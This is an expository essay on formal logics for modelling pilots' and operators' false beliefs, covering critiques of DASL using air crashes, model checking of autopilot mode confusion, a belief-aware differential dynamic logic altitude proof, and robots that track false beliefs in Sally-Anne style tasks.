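### Christmas Day and Air India 855

Alves and colleagues' report, which five Honeywell authors and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International wrote for NASA, examines ASL in an appendix dated May 2018. One of its test cases is Air India 855, a Boeing 747 that crashed into the sea after leaving Bombay for Dubai on 1 January 1978, killing all 213 people aboard. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-237B VT-EBD, Sunday 1 January 1978*, the captain's attitude indicator still showed a right bank after the wings had returned to level from a gentle turn.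 The captain queried the instrument, and the co-pilot replied that his own had "also toppled". Alves and colleagues explain that the co-pilot's indicator was actually showing the hard left bank that the captain had commanded. The flight engineer tried to draw the captain's attention to other instruments, but the captain did not consult them.

Nothing in ASL connects the captain's left bank to the statement that all the attitude indicators showed a right bank, so Alves and colleagues observe that "today is Christmas Day" could replace that statement. It was also false, since the aircraft crashed on New Year's Day. The same steps would then attribute the crash to the captain's not knowing that they did not know it was Christmas. The axiom is even worse if taken literally, because it also applies to "today is not Christmas Day". The captain would then have to believe both statements, which axiom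 D forbids.

Alves and colleagues acknowledge that every application of logic needs some goodwill in interpreting its symbols, and that Ahrenbach and Goodloe explain their intended meaning carefully, but they object that the formulas do not enforce that meaning. DASL largely answers this objection by giving each action its own precondition, so "today is Christmas Day" can enter the diagnosis of a left bank only if someone lists it as a condition for banking left safely. But DASL cannot check whether the list is sensible, so the objection is still a reason to doubt the second premise.

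Their other main objection is that a false belief would explain the crash more simply than failed negative introspection. They prove within ASL itself that the captain had a false belief. ASL implies that the captain believed they knew *p*. The captain also believed that whatever they knew was true, and therefore believed *p*, which was false.

The two diagnoses coincide in DASL but not in ASL, which lacks the axiom B *p* → K B *p*. In ASL, a pilot can correctly believe that *p* is false without knowing that they do not know *p*. Even in DASL, false belief is the more useful description, because deriving it does not require the disputed axiom B *p* → B K *p*. A designer who wanted only this diagnosis could omit the operator K, which would also avoid the collapse of knowledge into belief. Alves and colleagues also question the use of B K *p* where B *p* would do, and they are right to do so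 for this purpose.

The cockpit conversation is consistent with a false belief but does not prove one. The captain evidently had some doubt about the instrument before or while acting on it. The co-pilot's reply may have removed that doubt by suggesting that the two indicators agreed. Alves and colleagues describe the captain's error as a failure to question a hastily formed belief. A warning that the indicators disagreed would have addressed that failure directly.

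### Crews who knew that their instruments were faulty

Alves and colleagues reject the introspection diagnosis for Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603. They argue that the pilots knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without reliable air data. The records support the claim that the pilots knew. The Birgenair captain reported the fault on the runway. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, the Aeroperu crew noticed at about 200 to 300 feet that their airspeed and altitude readings were too low, and they declared an emergency.

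But a crew can know that something is wrong with their instruments and still have false beliefs about particular readings. About 24 seconds after the first officer's call to raise the nose for takeoff, the Birgenair captain said of his airspeed indicator, "It began to operate." JIAA investigators concluded that the apparent recovery led him to underestimate the problem. He engaged the autopilot about a minute later. If the listed precondition for engaging the autopilot had been "the captain's airspeed is correct", DASL would have attributed a false belief to him, probably correctly.

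The captain's beliefs then changed. When the first officer reported 200 knots and decreasing, the captain said that both pilots' airspeed indicators were wrong, although the first officer's was right. They agreed that the standby indicator was correct, but there is no sign that they compared all three. After the stall warning began, the captain asked, "What am I to do?" By then he knew that he did not understand the situation, so a monitor that attributed confidence to him would have been wrong.

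The aircraft could still be flown, contrary to what Alves and colleagues imply. The JIAA found that a crew could recover from a similar stall in a simulator using full thrust and the normal technique. It gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to recognise and respond to the stall warning. Missing air data contributed to their confusion, but they also had correct information that they did not use.

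In the similar case of Aeroperu 603, the pilots knew that their air data was unreliable but apparently still had a false belief about their altitude. RVS's *The Aeroperu B757 Accident* reports that the cockpit recording and the altimeters, which had stuck at over 9,000 feet, suggested that the pilots thought they were much higher than they were. Negative introspection held for "our instruments are working" but probably failed for "we are high above the sea", so any verdict on the crew's introspection depends on which statement the analyst chooses.

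Changing the axioms cannot guarantee that an unsafe action reveals a false belief. DASL can tie a proposition to an action, and a designer can report false beliefs instead of failed introspection. But a person may still act without believing that proposition, and a statement that describes the crew's beliefs accurately at one moment may not do so a minute later.

### Comparison with a simple alarm

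A much simpler device could use the same information to sound an alarm whenever a pilot made an input whose safety precondition was false, and to display the unmet conditions. It would need the first three premises but not the fourth.

We can compare the two using an input that is safe only if three conditions hold: *n*, the aircraft is in normal law; *l*, the left airspeed display shows a cruising speed; and *r*, the right one does too. In Ahrenbach's entries for Air France 447, which assume that the right-hand display was correct, the sensors indicate ¬*n*, ¬*l* and *r*. When the pilot makes the input, PR gives B(*n* ∧ *l* ∧ *r*), which implies B *n*, B *l* and B *r*.

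| Condition | According to the sensors | Belief inferred from the input | False belief diagnosed? | Does the alarm display it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*: normal law | False | B *n* | Yes | Yes |
| *l*: left airspeed cruising | False | B *l* | Yes | Yes |
| *r*: right airspeed cruising | True | B *r* | No | No |

For any number of conditions joined by "and", the beliefs diagnosed as false are exactly those that the sensors contradict. The input yields a belief in every condition, so the belief operator does not help distinguish between them, and B *q* ∧ ¬*q* is true of a listed condition *q* exactly when *q* is false. If the precondition has the form "at least one airspeed display is working", the logic is less specific than the alarm. It implies that the pilot believes at least one display is working, but not which one, while the alarm can report that both have failed.

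The alarm is also sometimes accurate when the diagnosis is wrong. On Air France 447, it would still have been accurate about the left airspeed display after the pilots had noticed the problem themselves.

When Birgenair 301 crashed, some aircraft already had simple alarms that detected disagreement between airspeed indicators without modeling the pilot's beliefs. According to the NTSB, the MD-11 displayed an amber caution that blinked for five seconds and stayed on until the indicators agreed. The Fokker 100 displayed "COMPARE SPEED" when the indicators differed by 10 knots or more. The NTSB recommended that Boeing add a caution to the 757 and 767.

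Alves and colleagues likewise prefer automation that finds the faulty source or challenges the action. They expect automated diagnosis would have caught the bad air data on both Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603 in time to abandon the takeoffs. This is plausible for Birgenair, whose captain saw the fault at 80 knots, but doubtful for Aeroperu. Taped static ports trap air at roughly runway pressure, so the readings would probably have looked normal until the aircraft began to climb.

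A belief model could add information if it estimated the pilot's beliefs from evidence besides the input those beliefs are supposed to explain. A monitor that took account of the Birgenair captain's remark on the runway could have withdrawn the inference that he thought both indicators worked, and instead warned him that continuing was dangerous. A model that carried beliefs forward could also warn the pilot before the next unsafe input. If a pilot made one input that was safe only if *p* and another that was safe only if ¬*p*, the model would show that the pilot had changed their mind or that PR had failed.

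Another way to get evidence is to ask the pilot. Alves and colleagues' requirements for an automated crew member include querying the pilot about inappropriate control inputs and unexpected or ambiguous actions. Asking the Birgenair captain "Do you want to continue with one airspeed indicator?" would have directly tested whether he knew about the fault. It would also have challenged the decision to continue, whatever he believed, although he would have had only a few seconds to answer.

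### The supervisor who does nothing

Both the alarm and the DASL monitor need an action to work on. The Three Mile Island operators' failure to close the backup valve produced no input. As the autopilot of Birgenair 301 raised the nose towards 15 degrees, the crew talked about the strange readings and at one point fell silent for 19 seconds. This is a serious gap in a method for supervisors, whose work is largely watching a machine and deciding whether to intervene.

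PR could be repaired by counting an omission as an action with its own safety precondition, but it would then attribute beliefs to people who may not hold them. Leaving the backup valve open at Three Mile Island was safe only if the relief valve was closed, so PR would imply that the operators believed it was closed. It would imply the same of an operator who was asleep or a trainee who had never heard of the valve, and it would attribute to everyone in the room a belief about each control they were not touching. An omission is better evidence of belief when the person has noticed a reason to act, had time to act, and chosen not to. The monitor would then have to establish what the person had noticed, which it could not infer from the omission alone.

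Alves and colleagues conclude that increasingly autonomous aircraft will probably need explicit models of what pilots know and believe. They call Ahrenbach and Goodloe's approach "not promising" and sketch an alternative that keeps the pilot's beliefs separate from the model of the aircraft. But they ultimately judge both approaches too preliminary to recommend adopting or rejecting either.

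## Keeping the operator's beliefs separate from the machine's state

DASL describes the aircraft, the pilot's beliefs and the pilot's actions in a single possible-worlds model. Engineers usually describe a machine as a set of variables with rules for changing them, so they would have to translate that description into logic before using DASL. Two other approaches keep the engineer's description and store the operator's beliefs beside it. One treats each belief as another variable, and the other, a logic called d4L, pairs the true value of a quantity, such as altitude, with the values the pilot considers possible.

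### Model checking and mode confusion

A state machine is a set of variables with rules for changing them. If each variable has finitely many possible values, a model checker can apply the rules in every possible order and examine every state they lead to. The engineer writes down a condition that should always hold. If the condition fails in any state, the model checker prints the sequence of events that led to the failure.

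In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this technique to mode confusion, in which a machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. He wrote one state machine for an autopilot and another for a pilot's mental model of it, ran both on the same events and checked whether they ever diverged.

His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude on the autopilot. This armed a function called altitude capture, which was supposed to end the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarmed capture because the new mode had taken over its job. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which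 cancelled the levelling mode. With capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb at that altitude. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby's version of the autopilot has two variables: its current mode and whether capture is armed. A third variable represents the pilot's belief that the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. In the mental model, pressing the capture button makes this belief true, and it stays true until the aircraft arrives or the pilot presses the button again. The belief is correct if capture is armed or the levelling mode is on. The tool, Murφ, took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that makes it false:

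1. The pilot arms capture. The belief is correct.
2. The aircraft nears the altitude, and the autopilot starts levelling off and disarms capture. The belief is still correct, although the mental model leaves out the change of mode.
3. The pilot selects a new rate of climb. The belief has not changed, but the aircraft will no longer stop.

If *p* is "the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude", then B *p* ∧ ¬*p* holds at the last line. The gap in the pilot's mental model did no harm at line 2 and produced a false belief only when the pilot acted on it.

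Nancy Leveson and a colleague had already found this problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby tested this repair with Murφ, he found that a pilot who selected altitude hold during the climb would now disarm capture without expecting to. He corrected that and found another discrepancy. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during levelling would expect the climb to continue when it would not. After one more change, the two machines agreed in all seven reachable states.

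Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that reverses the belief at random. He gave this pilot a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot consult it before every action. Murφ then found no case in which the pilot had a false belief after acting. But in this model, the pilot looks at the light and acts in the same instant. In the simulator, the display changed to show that capture was no longer armed a tenth of a second before the captain touched the control, too short a time for anyone to react.

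Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly from the pilot's mind, and Wang and Pinto still describe extracting an accurate one as a challenge. Rushby argues that a plausible model, taken from training materials for instance, is good enough for finding error-prone designs. That is reasonable for a designer, but when a monitor uses such a model, a discrepancy shows only what a pilot with that model would wrongly believe, not whether the pilot in the cockpit has it.

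### Air France 447 as a state machine

The pilot in Rushby's main model notices every event and goes wrong only through a faulty picture of the machine. In their appendix, Alves and colleagues describe a pilot whose beliefs about the present state can also be out of date. Their example is a much simplified Air France 447, written for SAL, a model checker from SRI International. It consists of three modules that all take each step together:

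- The aircraft module records whether the airspeed probes are clear, whether the autopilot and stall protection are on, whether the instruments conflict, and whether the aircraft is level, diving or stalled. Blocked probes switch off the autopilot and the protection, and can then make the instruments conflict. If the stick is back while the protection is off, the aircraft can stall.
- The pilot module records the position of the stick and the pilot's beliefs about the autopilot and the protection. A pilot who notices that the autopilot is off may or may not revise their beliefs about the protection. A pilot who believes that the autopilot is off but the protection is on, and who sees the instruments conflict, may pull the stick back.
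- The observer module checks that the pilot's beliefs about the protection are consistent.

The aircraft and the pilot can also do nothing at any step, which is how the model represents a pilot who has not noticed a change. Alves and colleagues asked SAL whether the aircraft could ever stall while the pilot's beliefs remained consistent. SAL found a path of four steps:

1. The probes become blocked, and the autopilot and stall protection switch off. The pilot does not react and believes that both are still on.
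2. The instruments conflict. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls the stick back.
4. The aircraft stalls, and the pilot realises that the protection is off.

No shorter path exists, because each step depends on a change made in the one before. The pilot holds the false belief about the protection after each of the first three steps, so a monitor that could detect it would have had two opportunities to warn the pilot before the pull. By the time of the stall, the belief is correct. This correction isn't significant in itself, since the rules would also have allowed the pilot to remain mistaken, but it shows that the beliefs a crew holds when an accident happens may differ from those that caused it.

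The consistency check is stricter than it should be. The model stores "the pilot believes the protection is on" and "the pilot believes the protection is off" as separate variables, which allows four combinations:

| Believes it is on | Believes it is off | Axiom D | Observer module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
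| No | No | Allowed | Forbidden |

Alves and colleagues intend the observer to enforce axiom D, which forbids only contradictory beliefs. Their observer also rejects a pilot who is unsure, and because it never withdraws a rejection, one moment of indecision rules out everything that follows. The path to the stall satisfies both the axiom and this stricter check, so their result stands. But in a model of Birgenair 301, the same check would exclude the captain, who asked "What am I to do?" The observer could be corrected by requiring only that the two belief variables are never both true.

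Axiom K does not apply to these belief variables, so the pilot in the SAL model draws only the conclusions that the modeller has written rules for. This is more realistic than perfect reasoning, but the modeller must anticipate every inference that matters.

The model's most important assumption is that pilots pull the stick back only if they believe the protection is on. Every stall in the model therefore follows a false belief by construction. PR makes the same link between action and belief in DASL, and the model provides no independent evidence for it. One of the BEA's explanations is surprise, where a startled pilot pulls back regardless of what they believe. If the model also had a rule for this, SAL would find stalls with no false belief. An advantage of the state machine is that this rule takes one line to add, whereas adding it to DASL would mean giving up the axiom on which the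 diagnosis depends.

Other researchers have also used model checking while keeping a belief operator. Wang and Pinto describe a study that added degrees of belief to a logic of time and knowledge and applied it to Air France 447. According to them, it reproduced the investigators' conclusion that the pilots believed none of the signals on the display just before the crash. In Ahrenbach's model of the first moments of the same emergency, the pilot flying believes that all three airspeed readings are normal. The two results concern different times and could both be true, but neither shows what the pilots believed throughout the flight.

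### Adding beliefs to a logic of motion

The SAL model describes the aircraft's attitude with three words and leaves out altitude, which can take infinitely many values. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can be used to reason about such quantities. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) presents it as a logic for hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps, such as pressing a button, with continuous motion. A dL program can set a variable, test a condition, choose between two actions, repeat an action, or let quantities change for a while according to a differential equation. The brackets work as in DASL, except that they contain a program. [*α*] φ means that φ is true after every possible run of *α*, and ⟨*α*⟩ φ means that φ is true after at least one. A typical safety claim has the form *start* → [(*control*; *motion*)\*] *safe*, which means that if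 the starting condition is true, the system remains safe however many times the controller acts and the machine then moves.

In *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Martins, Platzer and Leite extended differential dynamic logic (dL) to controllers that act on beliefs. They cite three crashes, with 574 deaths in total, in which minor sensor failures gave pilots false beliefs. The CPS-VO project description *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* calls Air France 447 a notorious example of the problem.

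The extended logic, d4L, gives each physical quantity a counterpart for what the pilot perceives. Let *alt* be the aircraft's true altitude and *perceived* the altitude the pilot perceives. A model has two separate parts. The physical state contains the one true value of *alt*. The believed states are the possibilities the pilot has not ruled out, each with its own value of *perceived*. B φ is true if φ is true in every believed state.

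This arrangement needs no arrows, because the pilot considers every believed state possible whichever of them is the starting point. Beliefs can be false because the physical state need not match any of the believed ones. In a model of Three Mile Island, the relief valve would be open in the physical state and closed in the only believed state.

Because *alt* has the same value in every believed state, B(*alt* > 1) means only that the altitude is above 1, whatever the pilot thinks. To express the false belief that the aircraft is above 1, a modeller must use both variables and write B(*perceived* > 1) ∧ *alt* ≤ 1.

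Ordinary programs change the physical state but not beliefs, so an aircraft can lose height without the pilot noticing. Beliefs change only through a learning operator, L. The operation L(*γ*) runs the program *γ* in every state the pilot considers possible, and the resulting states become the ones the pilot now considers possible. If *γ* is a choice between two events, the pilot learns that one of them happened but not which, so must allow for the outcomes of both.

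Looking at an altimeter is modeled as two steps inside this operator. The pilot first forgets the old altitude, so that *perceived* can be any number, and then keeps only the values that satisfy (*perceived* − *alt*)² ≤ ε², where ε is the altimeter's largest possible error. If the true altitude is 1.5, in units of 1,000 feet, and ε is 0.2, the pilot still considers every value from 1.3 to 1.7 possible.

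The forgetting is essential because without it, an observation could only eliminate old possibilities. Suppose the aircraft descends to 0.5 while the pilot still believes it is between 1.3 and 1.7. None of those values is within 0.2 of the true altitude, so the observation would eliminate all of them. The program would then have no runs, and "every run is safe" would be vacuously true.

### The altitude controller

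Martins and colleagues use these tools to prove that a simple controller never flies into the ground. The pilot looks at the altimeter, chooses to climb or descend at one unit of altitude per unit of time, and looks again within time *T*. The pilot descends only if B(*perceived* − *T* − ε > 0), that is, if every altitude they consider possible leaves enough room for both the descent and the altimeter's error. Otherwise, they climb.

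Climbing from above the ground is obviously safe. For the descent, the proof goes as follows:

1. After the observation, every believed value of *perceived* is within ε of *alt*, so B(*alt* ≥ *perceived* − ε).
2. The pilot descends only if B(*perceived* > *T* + ε).
3. Together these give B(*alt* > *T*).
4. *Alt* is the same in every believed state, so *alt* > *T* is true in the physical state too.
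5. Descending at one unit per unit of time for at most *T* therefore leaves the aircraft above the ground.

Line 1 relates the pilot's beliefs to the real altitude, and everything after it depends on this relation. One example in the paper limits only how far the perceived altitude can fall below the true one, so an altimeter could still read far too high. The formal proof limits errors in that direction, which is the dangerous one, and the two-sided bound limits errors in both directions.

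The proof does not require the pilot to consider a whole range of altitudes. It also covers a pilot who takes the altimeter's reading at face value, provided that the reading is within ε of the truth. Let *T* be 1, ε be 0.2 and the reading be 1.5. Subtracting 1 for the descent and 0.2 for the error leaves 0.3, which is positive, so the pilot may descend for one unit of time. What happens next depends on the true altitude:

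| Situation | Reading | True altitude before | True altitude after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reading | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest permitted error | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Faulty altimeter | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the same calculation puts the aircraft 400 feet below the ground, so it has crashed. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion did not apply because the altimeter's error was 0.9, which made the assumption in line 1 false. A pilot who followed the verified rule perfectly would have held a false belief, B(*perceived* > 1.2) while *alt* was 0.6, and could not have discovered this from the altimeter.

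The observation program in the paper cannot produce that last row. It builds the believed states around the true altitude, so at 0.6 the pilot would consider values from 0.4 to 0.8 and climb, whatever the altimeter showed. To represent a faulty altimeter, a modeller would have to give the reading its own variable and let it differ from the truth by more than ε. The safety claim would then, correctly, have no proof.

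The values that this program leaves always include the true altitude, so a pilot who has just looked cannot have a false belief about it. False beliefs appear as the aircraft moves. After descending from 1.5 to 0.5, the pilot still believes the altitude is between 1.3 and 1.7. This does no harm as long as the pilot looks again before acting, as the controller requires. If the pilot skipped the second look, the old beliefs would still satisfy the test, and the pilot would descend again, to −0.5. The logic thus distinguishes a false belief that the next observation will correct from one that will lead to an accident.

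Martins and colleagues acknowledge that their example does not strictly need a belief operator. In plain dL, *perceived* can be an ordinary variable that takes any value within ε of *alt*, so a claim about every run covers every possible reading. They prefer d4L for two reasons. First, the substitution fails for claims that at least one run has some property, such as the claim that the aircraft can reach its destination, because a proof could choose a run in which the altimeter is exactly right. Second, the substitution becomes confusing when a controller has one rule for what the pilot believes and another for what the pilot considers possible. A belief must hold under the worst error and a possibility only under the most favourable one, so the sign in front of ε changes. Both reasons are sound, but for proving that a controller of this kind is safe, the belief operator makes the model easier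 to read without making the proof stronger.

### Using the models at the design stage and in operation

Neither approach includes beliefs about beliefs. In d4L, B may contain statements about altitudes but not another B. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic (d4L) for Belief-Aware Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of talk slides by Martins, Platzer and Leite, notes that such beliefs would be easy to define but lack proof rules. In the SAL approach, an engineer could add a variable for what the aircraft's computer thinks the pilot believes, but it would have no connection to the pilot's actual belief unless the engineer wrote one. The restriction prevents the collapse of knowledge into belief, whose proof needs B K *p*, but it also rules out Bₘ(Bₒ *p* ∧ ¬*p*), the machine's belief that its operator is mistaken.

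The approaches differ most in what they can measure and how much work they require. Once the engineer has written the model, SAL and Murφ run automatically, and if they find a problem, they produce a scenario that shows why it occurs. Rushby reports that in hardware design such tools routinely examine tens of millions of states. But they can handle only finitely many values, so a modeller has to replace a numerical altitude with a category such as "near the selected altitude". *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines a model checker with a simulation to make up for the limitations of each in finding automation surprises.

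D4L handles real numbers and continuous motion directly, but someone has to construct the proof. Martins and colleagues wrote theirs out in the paper, which describes no software for the new logic. The project behind the paper had planned to implement its methods in the prover KeYmaera, according to CPS-VO. KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X, supports plain dL, and *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) embeds dL in a general proof assistant.

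Both approaches are for designers, who decide what the pilot in the model believes. A d4L program could include a monitor that sounds an alarm when B(*perceived* > 1) ∧ *alt* ≤ 1 holds. This would work within the model, because the program can read both the pilot's beliefs and the true altitude, but a computer on a real aircraft would have access to neither.

It can, however, check some of the assumptions behind a proof. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes a method for turning dL proofs into monitors that run during operation and hand control to a safe fallback when the measurements no longer fit the model. With the altimeter above, suppose a reading of 2.5 precedes a descent of one unit. The true altitude was between 2.3 and 2.7, so it should now be between 1.3 and 1.7, and the next reading should be between 1.1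 and 1.9. An altimeter stuck at 2.5 would fail this test. Comparing only consecutive readings would miss a slow drift, so the method also keeps a running estimate based on all earlier readings.

But they assume that each sensor stays within its stated error, and leave faults to methods that compare several sensors. An altimeter that always read 0.9 too high would show 2.5 at a true altitude of 1.6, and 1.5 after a descent to 0.6. Both readings fit the model exactly, so the monitor would detect no fault, and the next permitted descent would end at −0.4.

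This kind of monitor concerns the machine and its sensors. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, argues that an automated copilot would also need a model of the human pilot's beliefs during the flight. He points out that people in an emergency often become fixed on a wrong idea, as on Air India 855, and that giving them reasons may not be enough. The computer would search its model of the pilot's beliefs for the faulty one, much as it would search for a faulty component, and choose its explanation accordingly. He adds that the computer must also take advice, because the human is sometimes right. A computer that relied on the altimeter that read 0.9 too high would share the pilot's false belief and find nothing to correct. In that case, a pilot who looked out of the window and objected would be right.

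## Tracking what a person has and has not seen

A program needs evidence of what a pilot believes before it can search a model of those beliefs for a faulty one. DASL uses the pilot's actions as evidence, but an action can have several explanations, and a warning after the action may be too late. A record of what the person could have seen is another kind of evidence. Suppose an operator leaves the control room while a valve is closed, and a colleague opens it before the operator returns. A machine that recorded both the opening and the absence could infer that the operator still believes the valve is closed. It could do this before the operator acts, so the method would also work for a supervisor who does nothing.

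### The marble and the basket

The standard example is the Sally-Anne task from developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this must say where Sally believes the marble is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced tests of this kind in 1983 to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong.

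Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which DASL extends, describes Anne's action with an event model. Like DASL's action structures, it contains events with preconditions, and each person's arrows lead from an event to the events that the person would consider possible if it happened. Events can also have effects, which make statements true or false. Let *basket* be the statement that the marble is in the basket. Two events are enough:

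- Move: its precondition is *basket*, and its effect is to make *basket* false.
- Nothing: it can always happen, and it has no effects.

Anne knows she is making the move, so her arrow from Move leads back to Move. Sally is out of the room and does not suspect the move, so her arrow from Move leads to Nothing. Both arrows from Nothing lead back to Nothing.

The product update combines an event model with a model of what people believed beforehand. As in the Oscar example, it pairs each old world with the events that can happen there. It draws a person's arrow from one pair to another if that person had arrows from the first world to the second and from the first event to the second. In *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024), every statement keeps its old truth value unless the event changes it.

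Before the move there is one world, Start, where *basket* is true. Sally and Anne each have an arrow from Start to itself. The update then goes as follows:

1. Both preconditions are true at Start, so there are two new worlds. Moved pairs Start with Move, and Unmoved pairs Start with Nothing.
2. *Basket* is false in Moved, because Move changes it, and true in Unmoved.
3. Anne really did move the marble, so Moved is the actual world.
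4. Anne's arrow from Moved leads back to Moved.
5. Sally's arrow from Moved leads to Unmoved.
6. From Unmoved, both arrows lead back to Unmoved.

Bₛ stands for Sally's beliefs and Bₐ for Anne's. In Moved, Bₛ(*basket*) ∧ ¬*basket* is true, so Sally has a false belief. Anne believes that Sally has this false belief, and Sally believes that Anne still thinks the marble is in the basket. Sally's arrows have the same pattern as the operator's belief arrows in the model of Three Mile Island, with Moved in place of Stuck and Unmoved in place of Shut. The operator's arrows came from an investigation after the accident, whereas Sally's follow from a description of what happened and who was present.

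In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Bolander proposed adding statements about who can see whom, so that a program can work out the arrows between events by itself. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, use a simplified version. Each update makes two copies of the current model and applies the action's effects to only one of them. Anyone who can see the person acting has arrows that stay within the changed copy, while everyone else's arrows lead to the unchanged one. In their version of the task, Sally and Anne move a red cube between two boxes:

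| Event | Where the cube is | Where Sally believes it is | Where Anne believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the cube in box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Sally leaves the room | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Anne takes the cube out | In no box | Box 1 | In no box |
| Anne puts the cube in box 2 | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 |

### Watching through the window

In a harder version of the task, Sally secretly watches through a window and sees where the marble goes. Anne believes that Sally still thinks it is in the basket. This false belief about someone else's belief is called a second-order false belief. Such beliefs matter in a crew because a pilot who wrongly thinks a colleague saw the autopilot change mode has no reason to mention it.

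Buckingham and colleagues found that mA\*, a notation from which a program can build event models, gave the wrong result for this story. The program checked who was watching only in the actual world. Sally was watching there, so Anne came to believe that Sally had seen the move. Buckingham and colleagues corrected this by creating a separate version of Move for each set of observers that the model allows. One version can happen only in worlds where Sally is watching, and another only in worlds where she is not. Anne believes that Sally is not watching, so she believes that the version Sally does not see happened.

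Dissing and Bolander's simplified rule, as printed, also checks only the actual world, so it would fail when Sally watches through the window. They avoid this problem in their robot by assuming that everybody knows who is in the room.

### A robot that keeps track of beliefs

Dissing and Bolander installed their system on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes. Two cameras tracked the people's faces and bodies and the printed markers on the cubes and boxes. When a person's hand reached a cube, or a cube they were holding disappeared into a box, the software recorded an event and updated its model of everyone's beliefs.

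Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 trials. The robot identified the false beliefs correctly every time, but in most trials a participant had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually because the cube had moved too fast and its marker had blurred. The perfect score therefore shows how well the robot reasoned once people had made up for its faults in perception. If the robot had missed Anne's move and nobody had repeated it, the robot would have shared Sally's false belief and found nothing to correct.

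The paper does not describe a separate check of what the participants believed. This matters because a participant who leaves the room may well suspect that the cube has been moved.

The researchers also designed a test with three people on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, without programming the robot for it:

1. The cube starts in box 1, and A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
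3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

The robot correctly answered that A believed the cube was in box 2 and that A believed B thought it was in box 1. B in fact believed it was in box 2, which was true only because A happened to put it back where B had left it.

Pepper could also volunteer information. When someone said they had come to collect a particular cube, the robot announced which box it was in, unless the person already believed it was there. When someone reached for a box that they falsely believed held a cube, the robot told them where the cube was. It inferred the person's beliefs from its record of what they had seen, and used the reach only to identify which belief mattered. This avoids the main weakness of DASL, which infers a belief from the action that the belief is supposed to explain.

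The robot's check for a person collecting a cube does not distinguish between a false belief and no belief, but in this system the model never represents anyone as having no belief. The robot starts with a single world, from which each person has one arrow, and each update gives everyone exactly one arrow from every world, so everyone in the model is always certain about everything. The model would treat a newcomer who has no idea where the cubes are as certain that the cubes are where they were when the robot started. The announcement would still help the newcomer, but the robot would be wrong to diagnose a false belief.

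### Helping people with their plans

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo et al., 2022) combines belief tracking with a program for inferring what a person is trying to do. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Earlier robots that planned with epistemic logic used S5, which cannot represent false beliefs, so Shvo and colleagues used a planner based on KD45, which can.

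In one scenario, Alice puts a bowl in a cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves the bowl to a second cabinet. When Alice returns and picks up a can of soup, the program infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl in the first cabinet. It then plans for the robot to tell her where the bowl is. In another scenario, Alice is in the room but has her back to a phone charger while Bob takes it away. The program estimates which way she is facing, infers that she did not see Bob, and sends the robot to fetch a spare.

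Shvo and colleagues showed people videos of the robot and asked them to rate it. The published rank statistics imply that 39 participants saw the full system and 41 saw a comparison version. Those who saw the full system gave significantly higher ratings for helpfulness, and for recognising, predicting and adapting to people's thoughts. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the full system would have given the higher helpfulness rating about 80% of the time in the charger scenario, 86% in the kitchen scenario and 78% in a third scenario about a secret, counting a tie as half.

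These ratings show that viewers like a robot that appears to understand false beliefs, but they do not measure how reliably it detects them. The researchers scripted the robot's arm movements, placed the charger in its hand while the camera was off, and used a distorted recording of a human voice for its speech. In one condition of their separate computer simulations, the robot had false beliefs of its own, so its advice could send a person to the wrong place.

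### Planning around an absence

Both of these robots correct false beliefs after they have formed. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, plan ahead for the occasions when a person will be out of the room. In their main example, a robot and a human cook pasta. While the human fetches the pasta from another room, the robot can turn on the stove, salt the water and clean the counter. Their planner estimates the human's beliefs with two rules:

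- A person who is present when someone acts learns the effects of the action.
- A person who enters a place learns every fact there that the modeller has classed as observable.

When the human returns, they see that the stove is on. They can't see salt in water, so they still believe there is none and may add more. The planner treats a false belief as relevant if correcting it would change what the human is likely to do next, or the effects of doing it, so the belief about the salt is relevant. The human may also be wrong about the counter, but the planner ignores that mistake because only the robot cleans the counter.

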